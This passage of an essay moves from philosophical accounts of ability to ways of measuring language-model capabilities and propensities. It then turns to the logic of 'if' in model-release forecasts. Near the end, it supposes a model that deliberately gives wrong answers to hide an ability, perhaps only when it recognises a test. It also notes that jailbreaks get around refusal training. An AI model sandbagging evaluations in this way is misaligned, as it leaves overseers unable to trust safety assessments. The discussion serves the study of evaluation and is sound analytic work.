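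This case also shows that the verdict depends on which situations count as "relevant" and what proportion of successes counts as "sufficient". Jones might make 95% of these shots in calm weather and 40% in a gale, and there is no single correct set of days over which to average. The threshold for success also varies. Half might be enough for a risky long shot in basketball, but nobody would say that a surgeon can perform an operation that goes wrong every other time. Jaster holds that a good account of ability has to explain this dependence on context. The dependence matches the way people talk, but it also means that two people who accept her account and know the same facts can disagree about what someone can do, because they have different situations or a different threshold in mind.

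### Generic and specific ability

In an example Kittle takes from the philosopher Ann Whittle, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair beside a lake and watches a child drown. Ben still has the generic ability to swim, which concerns what a person can do across a range of circumstances. He lacks the specific ability, which concerns a particular time and place. Nobody would blame him for letting the child drown, because blame depends on the specific ability.

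On the act conditional analysis, Ben can't swim now because no action available to him would result in his swimming. He has the generic ability because, in enough normal situations, some available action would. What counts as normal depends on the activity. For the claim that George can make great ratatouille, normal situations are those where he has the ingredients and tools. Jaster's account can make the same distinction by changing which situations count as relevant. Ben swims in nearly all the relevant situations where he intends to if they include days when he is free, but in none if the ropes stay on in every one.

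Defenders of the simple analysis can also use this distinction to partially answer the golfer example. Perhaps Jones could make shots of that kind but could not make that particular shot, and the feeling that he "could have made it" concerns only the generic ability.

"Can" is also ambiguous in another way. "John can speak Greek" might mean that he is fluent or only that he, unlike an ape, could learn. Mandelkern and colleagues explain the two meanings by where "normally" applies. If John is fluent, there is normally something he can do that results in his speaking Greek. If he is only able to learn it, there is something he can do now that would make him someone who normally speaks it.

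Kittle objects that some abilities have no normal conditions. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Suppose their friends are at a heavy metal concert and wonder who could perform the trick there. "Mary can memorise a pack" is then true and "Marty can memorise a pack" is false. If normal conditions included both kinds of music, both sentences would be true. Being at the concert doesn't settle which conditions are normal either, because the friends might be discussing who could do the trick at a classical concert tomorrow, and then Marty is the one who can.

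Spelling out the conditions removes the difficulty, because "Mary can memorise a pack while heavy metal is playing" doesn't depend on what anyone considers normal. Speakers can add as much detail as they like. Kittle starts with "Dina is able to drive a 16-seater minibus", then adds "along narrow, icy roads", then "one-handed". Each addition narrows the ability, but all three versions are still generic because none includes a date. A claim about ability can be very detailed without establishing what someone can do at a particular time.

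### How likely it is that someone can

People also talk about the chance that someone can do something. Mandelkern (2024) uses this in *Chance, Ability, and Control* to argue that ability doesn't require control. He had taken a different view in his paper with Schultheis and Boylan, which called an ability claim a kind of "hypothetical guarantee".

Suppose Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, by pure luck, and will throw again at 3 pm. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit it then is obviously 0.1%. But if ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we know she has no real control over where the dart goes. It would also be zero if ability required success in a sufficient proportion of attempts, because we know she falls far short of that. The argument is therefore also a potential problem for Jaster's account, at least as an account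 of specific ability.

One might suspect that people who answer 0.1% are really estimating the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye. Mandelkern tests this with a case in which the two numbers differ. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws in basketball, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she will make a free throw is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. But if the coach asks an assistant how likely it is that Ginger *can* make one, the natural answer is 10%. That is the chance that she makes the shot given that she tries. He proposes that, as a default,

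$$P(S \text{ can do } X) = P(S \text{ does } X \mid S \text{ tries to do } X).$$

The simple conditional analysis would explain this equation if the probability of an "if" sentence is the probability of its second part given its first.

Suppose Alice is about to draw a card from a shuffled pack. Kenny would say that she can't draw a red card, because she has no control over the colour. Mandelkern replies that there is a 50% chance that she can, and that it would be wrong to assert that she can only because 50% is too low a probability to justify the assertion.

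The evidence for this is modest. Mandelkern relies on his own judgements, informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, whose languages separate "was able to" from "managed to" more clearly than English does. *Probabilities, Free Will* (Mandelkern, 2024), a handout for a seminar on ability, also includes an awkward case from the philosopher Paolo Santorio. A mediocre player is about to throw a dart, and a magician will guide it to the target whatever the player does. The player is certain to hit the target if he throws, but on one reading it doesn't sound true that he is able to hit it. Santorio concludes that the result has to depend on the player, which is close to requiring control.

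The equation gives the wrong answer for the red sweet. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Larry's phobia has vanished overnight. If it has, he might try to take a sweet, and would certainly succeed if he tried. If it hasn't, he won't try. The probability that he takes a sweet given that he tries is then 100%, since he tries only if he is cured. But the probability that he can take one is surely about 1%. The two differ because his trying would be evidence that he is cured.

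Hindsight is also a problem in the golfer example. Before the shot, the equation might give a 95% chance that Jones can make it. Once we know he tried and missed, the probability on the right-hand side is zero, although it still seems that he could have made it.

Mandelkern accepts that well-known counterexamples to the simple analysis refute the equation as a general law. He keeps it as a default and suggests that the act conditional analysis could explain the exceptions, but that analysis produces some strange probabilities of its own. Suppose Ann may draw one card, without looking, from either of two shuffled packs. What is the chance that she can draw a club? One natural answer is 1/4. Another is 1, because there is certainly a club that she would draw if she happened to reach for it. But suppose the available actions are drawing from the first pack and drawing from the second. The chance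 that at least one of these would produce a club is

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{7}{16},$$

and it is doubtful that anybody would give that answer. Mandelkern suspects that people divide up the options either as coarsely or as finely as possible, and never in between. He admits that this is vague.

### Whether trying already takes ability for granted

Kittle thinks that no analysis based on trying can handle the case of the red sweet. Suppose Larry doesn't know that he has a phobia. He can deliberate and reasonably decide to take a sweet, so the action seems available to him, and he would still take one if he tried. But when it is time to take one, he can't even try. Kearl and Wallace describe a similar case in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, in which a well-meaning therapist has misled the patient about her phobia.

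Kittle argues that fixing the analysis by requiring that the person also be able to try makes it circular. These philosophers take trying to be doing whatever one thinks the action requires, not a separate event that comes before it, so asking whether Larry can try is just asking whether he can act. The added condition must capture what it is to be able to try, or cases like Larry's will remain counterexamples. But a condition that captures this is already an account of ability, so the conditional is no longer needed.

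Finding a condition that works is hard. In 1967, Roderick Chisholm required that nothing in the circumstances be sufficient to cause the person not to try. Kittle's counterexample is Kasumi, who has unknowingly entered a prize draw for a car. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to say that she has won, after which she would only need to confirm her details. In an undetermined world, nothing before 1:05 rules out her claiming the car at 1:06, and if she tried to confirm her details she would secure it. Chisholm's account therefore puts the car within her power, even though the phone doesn't ring and she had no power to make it ring.

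Kearl and Wallace put the problem in terms of basic actions, which a person performs without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm or deciding where to go for lunch. They accept that the objective reading of the act conditional analysis can deal with the misled patient, since the full facts include her phobia. But that reading doesn't fully explain what makes an action available. Jones could make the shot because he could aim to the right of the tree, and he could do that because he could try to, but the reading doesn't explain what it is to be able to try.

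They find the same gap in the notes David Lewis left for an analysis of ability in terms of obstacles, which also take basic actions for granted. On Lewis's account, a person can do X if some basic action would amount to doing X and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle, such as a phobia, must be something that would still prevent the action if things were slightly different.

Some abilities may not involve trying at all. Kearl and Wallace borrow this point from Barbara Vetter and give the example of an American football player who sees a gap and runs through it without trying to do anything in particular. They argue that if he counts as trying in some minimal sense, then trying means too little to serve as the foundation for an analysis of ability. Since every analysis of this type has failed so far, they expect future ones to fail too, though they don't claim to have proved it.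 Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that a related account, which treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, runs into some of the same problems.

How much this matters depends on what the analysis is for. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify claims about ability without reducing ability to something else. Kearl and Wallace allow that conditionals might still tell us which sentences containing "can" are true, but object to using them to explain what ability *is*. If the question is whether a healthy woman can swim across a river, there is little harm in assuming that she can move her arms. With Larry, the same assumption would settle the question in advance, because trying is what he can't do. Jaster's account, which relies on intending, raises a similar question about what it takes to be able to intend something.

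### A yes-or-no matter, a degree or a probability

On both the simple analysis and the act conditional analysis, a specific ability is a yes-or-no matter. The answer may be unknown or indeterminate, and on the act conditional analysis it may depend on which actions count as available. But neither analysis ranks people who can make a given shot by how able they are to make it. The act conditional analysis does use a proportion for generic ability, but only to decide whether the generic claim is true.

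On Jaster's account, ability comes in degrees because the proportion of successes does. A basketball player who makes 90% of her free throws is more able than one who makes 60%. Whether a player "can" make a free throw is still a yes-or-no question, but the threshold depends on context. Both players can if the threshold is 50%, and only the better player can if it is 80%.

Mandelkern attaches a probability to a yes-or-no claim. If a player makes 60% of shots like this one, there is a 60% chance that she can make this shot. Jaster's account has the same number, but there it measures something else. If the threshold for ability is a success rate of one half and we know the player's record, then on that account she is able to make shots like this one, with no remaining uncertainty.

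The two accounts also differ when nobody knows how good a player is. Suppose a coach thinks a new player is equally likely to make every free throw or to make none. On Mandelkern's account, there is a 50% chance that she can make the next one, the same as for a steady player who makes half of her free throws. On Jaster's account, the steady player has the ability to a middling degree, while the new player has it either completely or not at all. The difference doesn't matter if the coach needs only one free throw. But if each player takes ten, the steady player has about a 0.1% chance of missing them all, assuming her shots are independent, and the new player has a 50% chance.

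## What it means for a language model to have a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts the conditional analysis of human ability to language models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. It is harder to tell whether a model is trying than whether a person is, because the model may refuse a request, answer a different question, or repeat a correct answer from its training data without working anything out. Most of the paper develops a meaning of "tried" that evaluators can check and that doesn't require the model to have intentions.

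### Making a capability measurable

Evaluators first have to decide what counts as exercising the capability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Testers could show him vases and compare his verdicts with the known answers, or ask him to list the features that distinguish forgeries. Kevin might do well on only one of these tests.

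Harding and Sharadin call a choice of this kind an "operationalisation construct". It consists of queries, which are individual cases for testing the ability, and a rule for what counts as success on each one. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The queries should resemble the intended use. If users will mostly ask a model to judge reviews of romantic comedies, a test of whether it can tell good reviews from bad ones should include many reviews of romantic comedies. There may never be a good benchmark for some capabilities, such as writing beautiful poetry, but a model could still have them.

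The same query can be given to a model as different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the model may handle one better than the other. The wording is one of the background conditions, along with sampling settings, tools and filters. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the trained network that takes in a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Everything else is background, including the program that cuts text into tokens.

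They regard this boundary as a convention. As a general rule, they count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. A bank that buys a finished product can reasonably treat the product's filters as part of the system, as long as it states this in its prediction.

### The definition

On one view, a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably over many queries in at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning have something like this in mind. This view is better than one that requires only a single success, because a program that outputs random tokens will occasionally produce any given sentence, though it can do almost nothing. Reliable success in one set of conditions is enough, so a badly worded prompt doesn't count against the model.

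It still counts successes that have nothing to do with the capability. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Language models do similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two shared enough words. Its performance dropped on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

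Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if and only if:

A language model has the capability to do X when, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across queries if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X.

Here, "tries" is shorthand for the part about explanation, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a model "really" tries. A model that outputs the right sum because it is copying a number from the prompt isn't trying to add in this sense, so its success is not evidence that it can add.

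### How to tell whether a model is trying

A good explanation of behaviour also predicts what would have happened under different conditions. Harding and Sharadin use this idea to test whether a model's output is an attempt at a task. The output counts as an attempt if it changes when testers change something relevant to the task and stays the same when they change something irrelevant.

Suppose a tester asks "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester changes 23 to 24, but not when the tester rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The model answers correctly, but it isn't attempting to add, because it still answers 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the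 model may happen to answer 57. This isn't an attempt to add either, because replacing "+" with "plus" will probably change the answer even though the sum is the same.

An attempt doesn't have to succeed. A model that makes a mistake in carrying digits can still respond to changes to the numbers in the question as a model that is adding would. A refusal normally fails this test of whether a model is attempting the task, because "I can't help with that" stays the same whatever the numbers are.

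The test doesn't suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the text is relevant, so testers may struggle to find an irrelevant one. It can also be hard to know how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

### Discarding the non-attempts

The evaluation protocol follows from the definition. Evaluators fix the task, generate many queries, and run all of them under several sets of background conditions. They then apply a preregistered test of whether the model is trying to do the task, and discard every output that fails it. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

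This also makes comparisons between models fairer. Evaluators can give each model the prompts that suit it best without worrying that one prompt supplies the answer, because repeating a supplied answer does not count as attempting the task.

Suppose evaluators run 200 queries. The model attempts 150 and succeeds on 120. Its attempt rate is 75%, and it succeeds on 80% of its attempts. If none of the 50 non-attempts is right by accident, its overall success rate is

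$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) = \frac{150}{200} \times \frac{120}{150} = 60\%.$$

Now suppose users find wordings that raise the attempt rate to 95%, so the model attempts 190 of every 200 queries. If the 40 extra attempts succeed as often as the others, the model succeeds on 152 queries, or 76%. But the model may have been avoiding the harder queries. If it succeeds on only half of the extra 40, the total is 140, or 70%.

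A report that gave only the 60% overall success rate would not distinguish this model from one that attempts every query and fails on 40%. Rewording the queries could not improve the second model's results by making it try more often, because it already attempts them all. The 80% is not enough by itself either, because a model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts but attempts only one query in twenty succeeds on only 4% of queries. A reader who wants to know what will happen when users or safeguards change needs both numbers.

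OpenAI's biology test of GPT-6 Astra shows how refusals can affect a capability estimate. The gap between Astra's two scores, 63% and 90%, implies that it avoided about 27% of the questions and attempted about 73%. It therefore succeeded on about 86% of the questions it attempted (63/73), which is above OpenAI's warning line. That 86% would be the better estimate of what Astra could do without refusals, provided the questions it avoided were no harder than the rest.

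The two rates also help explain what different techniques do. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in a prompt works partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. They argue that training on human feedback, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the attempt rate and leaves the underlying capability in place. As evidence, they point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that jailbreak prompts get around it. They recommend measuring and reporting a model's propensity to try when people care how often it will actually do something.

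The protocol becomes less trustworthy as it discards more outputs. If the model attempted only 10 of the 200 queries and succeeded on 8, its rate would still be 80%, but a 95% confidence interval would be about 45% to 97%, compared with about 73% to 86% for 120 successes in 150. The ten queries might also be unusual. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases and suggest that evaluators may need to look at the model's internal states.

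### Capabilities in a particular deployment

Evaluators often want to know what a model can do in one deployment, such as a company's web app. To test this, Harding and Sharadin would choose queries like those the app will receive and hold fixed everything that users can't change. In many apps, that leaves only the prompt free to vary. When testing whether the model is trying, evaluators would likewise make only changes that could occur in that app.

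Memorising can be good enough. Kevin could do a good job for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has seen before. He has the ability to detect forgeries in that job, though not in general. A prediction about his work would hold until the auctioneer accepted an unfamiliar vase, so it should include the condition that Kevin has seen every vase before.

Harding and Sharadin also imagine a filter, separate from the model, that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind, which real filters don't manage. On their account, the model keeps its generic ability to produce those outputs but lacks the deployment-specific one, much as Ben can still swim in general while he is tied to the chair. Someone predicting what customers will get from the app needs to know about the deployment-specific ability. The generic ability matters more for deciding how carefully to guard the model's files,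 since a thief could run the model without the filter.

A harder case is a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the model has lost the ability. But it may still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried, just as Larry would take a red sweet if he tried. The protocol doesn't help, because there would be no attempts to score.

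They suggest that their account could borrow the idea of a practically available action from the act conditional analysis. For a language model, they would measure how available an action is by the probability that the model outputs text that counts as performing it. This handles the case of a model that never tries, but it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, so the line between capability and propensity becomes less sharp than the rest of their account suggests.

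### Task demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from a different philosophical idea. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what would happen in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure how fragile it is, one finds out how much force it takes to break it. They write the general form as

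$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

where *v* is the behaviour of interest, *π* stands for the features of the context that influence it, and *θ* for the properties of the system. Evaluators keep the system the same, vary the context, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For a capability, the features to vary are the demands of the task. If *v* is a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The measurement is either the whole relationship between these demands and success or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps the model can handle reliably. Evaluators can fit a curve to the whole relationship.

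A propensity varies with incentives. Voudouris and colleagues describe their example as a propensity for honesty, although they would record whether the model gives instructions it isn't supposed to give. Evaluators would vary how strongly the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether someone appears to be monitoring the conversation. These features may change whether the model writes the instructions, but they don't make the instructions harder to write.

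Voudouris and colleagues object to average scores because they mix cases with different demands. They compare using such scores to measuring the heat of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators happened to be available. Likewise, a score of 62.5% on a set of maths problems depends on which problems the set happens to include.

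Evaluators could also use their approach to estimate behaviour that would be too dangerous to test. They could measure performance on harmless tasks that share demands with the dangerous task, then extrapolate, as engineers estimate when a beam will fail without breaking it. They would need to know which demands the tasks share, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of what makes problems hard for language models, or of what makes models deceive people.

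Evaluators also have to rate the context before they see how the model performs. Otherwise, "difficult" would only mean that the model failed. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, show how imprecise such ratings can be. They wrote scales for 28 propensities, such as risk aversion and cooperativeness, and had one language model write questions for each one. Each question came with a range on a seven-point scale, within which a system should choose the right answer. A second model rated the questions without seeing the intended ranges. It gave the same range for 30.5% of the questions and was within one point at both ends for 83.2%.

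### Too much or too little of a propensity

More of a capability generally helps with a task, but this isn't true of propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both miss the best option even if they can do the arithmetic.

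Attempting more can lower success for the same reason. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, each paired with a passage of text. Half the questions had no answer in the passage, and the right response was to say so. A model that always offered an answer could score at most 50%. The gain from 60% to 76% in the earlier example therefore depends on every query being one the model should attempt.

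Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about propensities improves predictions of success. They trained a program to use ratings of the capabilities a question requires to predict whether a model would answer it correctly, and then added ratings for propensities. On six existing benchmarks, the added ratings made no clear difference when the program had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark. On a benchmark it had not been trained on, they raised its accuracy by an average of 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, but the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with people.

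### How the two accounts fit together

Harding and Sharadin sort a model's outputs into attempts and non-attempts, while Voudouris and colleagues sort the features of the context. If a model refused to explain a laboratory procedure, Harding and Sharadin would exclude the refusal when judging capability but include it when calculating how often the model attempts the task. Voudouris and colleagues would ask whether the model still refuses when the incentives change. Discarding non-attempts guards against mistaking reluctance for inability, which could happen if evaluators varied only the difficulty of the procedure and counted every refusal as a failure.

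The expression from Voudouris and colleagues includes information that a single success rate leaves out. For example, a model might succeed on 80% of its attempts at two-digit sums but on 5% of its attempts at eight-digit sums. The expression is also close to a conditional prediction, with *v* as the outcome and *π* and *θ* as parts of the condition. Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, though the protocol produces both rates in reaching it.

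Both accounts require evaluators to be clear about what they are testing. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, although the glass and box together are not. Harding and Sharadin treat the perfect filter in the same way.

The two can be combined:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) = P(\text{attempt} \mid \pi) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, \pi).$$

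A demanding task can reduce how hard a model tries, as well as its chance of success when it does try. Evaluators therefore can't assume that incentives affect only the attempt rate and demands affect only success given an attempt, which would let them measure the two separately and multiply them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found this effect when it gave models a set of up to five blocks and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement was slightly inaccurate. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements.

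Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its skills by

$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its skills} - \text{random performance}}.$$

They estimate the "full use" figure from how well the model does each step separately. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm, full use of the model's skills would give 18 cm, and its actual towers averaged 17 cm, the score would be two-thirds. Most of the models they tested scored below 1 on some tasks, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. But the results show that a model can make only a partial effort. The protocol would count that as a full attempt, so the success rate given an attempt would understate what the model can do.

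### Whether behaviour shows what a model is trying to do

Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly and then adds one, so it answers 58 to "What is 23 + 34?" If the tester changes 23 to 24, the model answers 59, and if the tester changes only the wording, it still answers 58. The model therefore passes the behavioural test for trying to add, and the protocol records its wrong answers as failed attempts. But a model could add the extra one deliberately to hide its ability, perhaps only when it recognises a test. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows for this, because "adding and then adding one" explains the answers better than "trying to add" does. Their test can't separate the two explanations, since it checks only whether the answer changes, not what it changes to.

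Even an honest model can give mixed results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small OpenAI model navigate grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, which suggests that it was trying to reach the goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key.

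The key is as irrelevant to the goal as the rotation, so whether the model passes depends on which irrelevant changes the testers think of. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of all the runs with the useless key. It seems more sensible to say that it was trying to reach the goal and was easily distracted than to decide, as a strict tester might, that the runs with a detour were not attempts.

Arghal and colleagues argue that evaluators should also examine a model's internal activity. From this activity, the researchers recovered a rough map of the maze the model was in, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves it was about to make. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle which explanation is best, and expect internal evidence to help.

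How serious the problem is depends on how the result will be used. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, so evaluators can often estimate the attempt rate well without settling what the model is "really" doing. A forecaster who expects the same requests and conditions as in the test can use the overall success rate directly. The problem is most serious when evaluators want to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks a dangerous capability, because a deliberate failure can look just like one caused by inability.

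### Why "in some background conditions" is not a forecast

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. This makes sense as an account of "can", because a model shouldn't count as lacking a capability just because it was given a bad prompt. But those conditions might include a long, peculiar prompt that hardly any user would write. Negative findings also remain as hard to establish as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a small amount of further training could replace part of the search for the right conditions, and that the compute used in this training could indicate how hard the capability is to bring out.

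Suppose a model attempts 5% of plain requests for a restricted procedure and gets it right in 60% of those attempts, so it provides a correct procedure for 3% of plain requests. With a special prompt, it attempts 90% and gets 80% of those right, for an overall rate of 72%. If 80% counts as reliable, the model has the capability. But if only 2% of the requests use the special prompt, the rate across all requests is

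$$0.98 \times 3\% + 0.02 \times 72\% \approx 4.4\%.$$

If the prompt spreads and 10% of requests use it, the rate rises to 9.9%, though the model's capability hasn't changed.

Deployment-specific ability narrows the range of conditions but doesn't remove this problem. It still depends on whether there is some prompt that users of the app could write, not on how many will write it. Harding and Sharadin don't offer their definition as a forecast. Their advice to report a model's propensity to try gives a forecaster part of what they need, but the forecaster also has to estimate how often each kind of request will occur.

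## What "if" means in "if we deploy it"

Suppose a forecaster has estimated how often each kind of request will occur, and a developer reports that if it releases its new model, there is a 4.4% chance of a serious incident in the first year. Even when the report specifies the system, the users, the outcome and the period, readers can interpret the figure in three ways, depending on what they think "if" means.

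### Three readings of one sentence

In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2020) give the example of Anna, who is wondering whether to run a marathon. Her friends believe she is too ill to finish, but know she is too sensible to run unless she is fit enough. They accept "If Anna does run, she will finish", because her running would show they were wrong about her illness. They reject "If Anna were to run, she would finish", because they think she is ill. Mellor and Bradley call the "does run" sentence evidential and the "were to run" sentence causal, though they acknowledge that some philosophers reject the distinction.

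An outsider could reason the same way about an AI developer. If the company releases its model, things will probably go well, because it would have held back a dangerous one. But if someone were to release the model regardless of whether it was dangerous, things might go badly.

An invented example puts numbers on the difference. Suppose 70% of new models are safe and 30% are risky. Developers can't tell for certain which are which, but their checks are fairly good, so they release 90% of the safe models and 20% of the risky ones. A released model causes an incident with probability 2% if it is safe and 30% if it is risky. For 1,000 models, the expected numbers are:

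| | Safe | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Models that developers release | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Incidents from those models | 12.6 | 18 | 30.6 |
| Models that developers withhold | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| Incidents if developers had released those too | 1.4 | 72 | 73.4 |

On the evidential reading, the report's figure is the rate of incidents among models that developers actually release, which is 30.6 in 690, or 4.4%.

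On the interventional reading, someone releases the model regardless of what it is like. The figure then covers all 1,000 models, including those developers would have withheld, and is 104 in 1,000, or 10.4%.

On the counterfactual reading, the figure is the chance that releasing this particular model would lead to an incident, given what we already know about it. If we don't know what the company decided, this chance is also 10.4%. If we know that the company withheld the model, the model is more likely to be risky, because 240 of the 310 withheld models are. The chance then rises to 73.4 in 310, or about 23.7%.

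### Adams, Stalnaker and conditional bets

Philosophers first tried to connect "if" with probability through the evidential reading. In the 1960s Ernest Adams proposed that how readily a person may assert "if A, C" depends on P(C | A), the conditional probability of C given A. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, made the stronger proposal that "if A, C" is a proposition, something that can be true or false, and that its probability of being true equals P(C | A).

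Stalnaker explains conditional probability in terms of conditional bets, which the parties cancel unless a stated condition holds. The commuter whose bus is late on 40% of wet days could stake $10 on a late bus, on condition that it rains. At fair odds, she would collect $25 if it rained and the bus was late, lose her $10 if it rained and the bus was on time, and get her $10 back if it stayed dry.

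She could get the same results from two ordinary bets, $7.50 on a dry day (probability 75%) and $2.50 on a day that is both wet and late (probability 10%). A dry day pays $10, so she breaks even. A wet day pays $25 if the bus is late and nothing if it is punctual. Since the two arrangements always pay the same, their odds have to agree, which gives the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and C) divided by P(A).

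A prediction about released models works like a conditional bet. If the company withholds the model, the prediction is neither right nor wrong.

### Lewis's triviality argument

In 1976, David Lewis proved that Stalnaker's stronger proposal has absurd consequences. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Triviality and Tenability*, set out his argument in a few steps, illustrated here with the commuter's bus. Let R stand for rain, L for a late bus, and R → L for "if it rains, the bus will be late". The proposal is that P(R → L) = P(L | R) for every reasonable set of beliefs, including those a person has after learning something new.

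1. The bus is either late or not, so the ordinary rules of probability give

$$P(R \to L) = P(R \to L \mid L)\,P(L) + P(R \to L \mid \neg L)\,P(\neg L).$$

2. Suppose the commuter learns that the bus is late. The proposal must hold for her new beliefs too. She is now certain of L, so for her the probability of L given R is 1. Therefore P(R → L | L) = 1.

3. Suppose she learns instead that the bus is on time. The probability of L given R is now 0, so P(R → L | ¬L) = 0.

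4. Putting these values into the first equation gives P(R → L) = P(L). But the proposal says that P(R → L) = P(L | R), so P(L | R) = P(L).

The commuter's chance of a late bus would therefore have to be the same on wet days as on all days, but it is 40% on wet days and 17.5% overall. The proposal can hold only in trivial cases, such as when rain doesn't affect whether the bus is late.

One objection is that step 2 and step 3 can't both describe realistic learning. People usually learn something very specific, and if L is specific then "not L" is vague. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted this and proved a version that uses only the specific things a person might learn. Another objection is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence, since they might have misread it. Lewis also proved a version in which learning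 raises the probability of the evidence, but not to 1.

As Edgington (1986) summarises the result, no proposition has a probability that always equals the probability of C given A. The result does not affect conditional probability or Adams's claim about when people may assert a conditional. Lewis calls Adams's claim well established, though he thinks it needs a different explanation.

Lewis's argument is also compatible with the view that the meaning of "if" changes with the speaker's evidence. Boylan and Mandelkern defend a version of this view. On this view, when the commuter learns that the bus is late, "if it rains, the bus will be late" then expresses a different proposition, so step 2 doesn't give the probability of the original one.

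Another way to avoid Lewis's result is to say that "if A, C" is neither true nor false when A is false. Its "probability" is then the probability that it is true given that it is either true or false, which equals P(C | A). Schwarz's *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* explains that this works because such a "probability" breaks the ordinary rules used in step 1. The drawback is that we can no longer combine the probabilities of "if" sentences as we combine other probabilities. The paper also notes that Lewis had sketched a similar idea in a textbook he abandoned in 1969.

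An evaluation report can avoid most of this dispute. The 4.4% figure is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities, and it means the same thing whether or not "if the company releases the model, there will be an incident" is a proposition. But the author still has to tell readers that the figure is this ratio, because people don't always interpret "if" that way.

Boylan and Mandelkern show this with an example. Ginger picks a coin at random from 60 double-headed coins, 20 fair ones and 20 double-tailed ones, looks at it and decides whether to flip it. She flips a double-headed coin only a third of the time but always flips the others. How likely is it that if she flips the coin, it will land heads? One answer is 50%, because she flips 20 double-headed coins for every 20 fair and 20 double-tailed ones, so half of her flips land heads. Another is 70%, because 60 of the 100 coins would certainly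 land heads if flipped and 20 would do so half the time.

Boylan and Mandelkern think both answers are reasonable. If a bet is off unless Ginger flips the coin, its fair price is 50 cents for a $1 payout. But someone who sees that the coin is double-headed might fairly claim to have won even if Ginger never flips it, and under that rule the fair price is 70 cents. The model release has the same structure, except that the developers' choices make release look safer than it is, while Ginger's choices make flipping the coin look worse than it is.

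### Choosing whether to release

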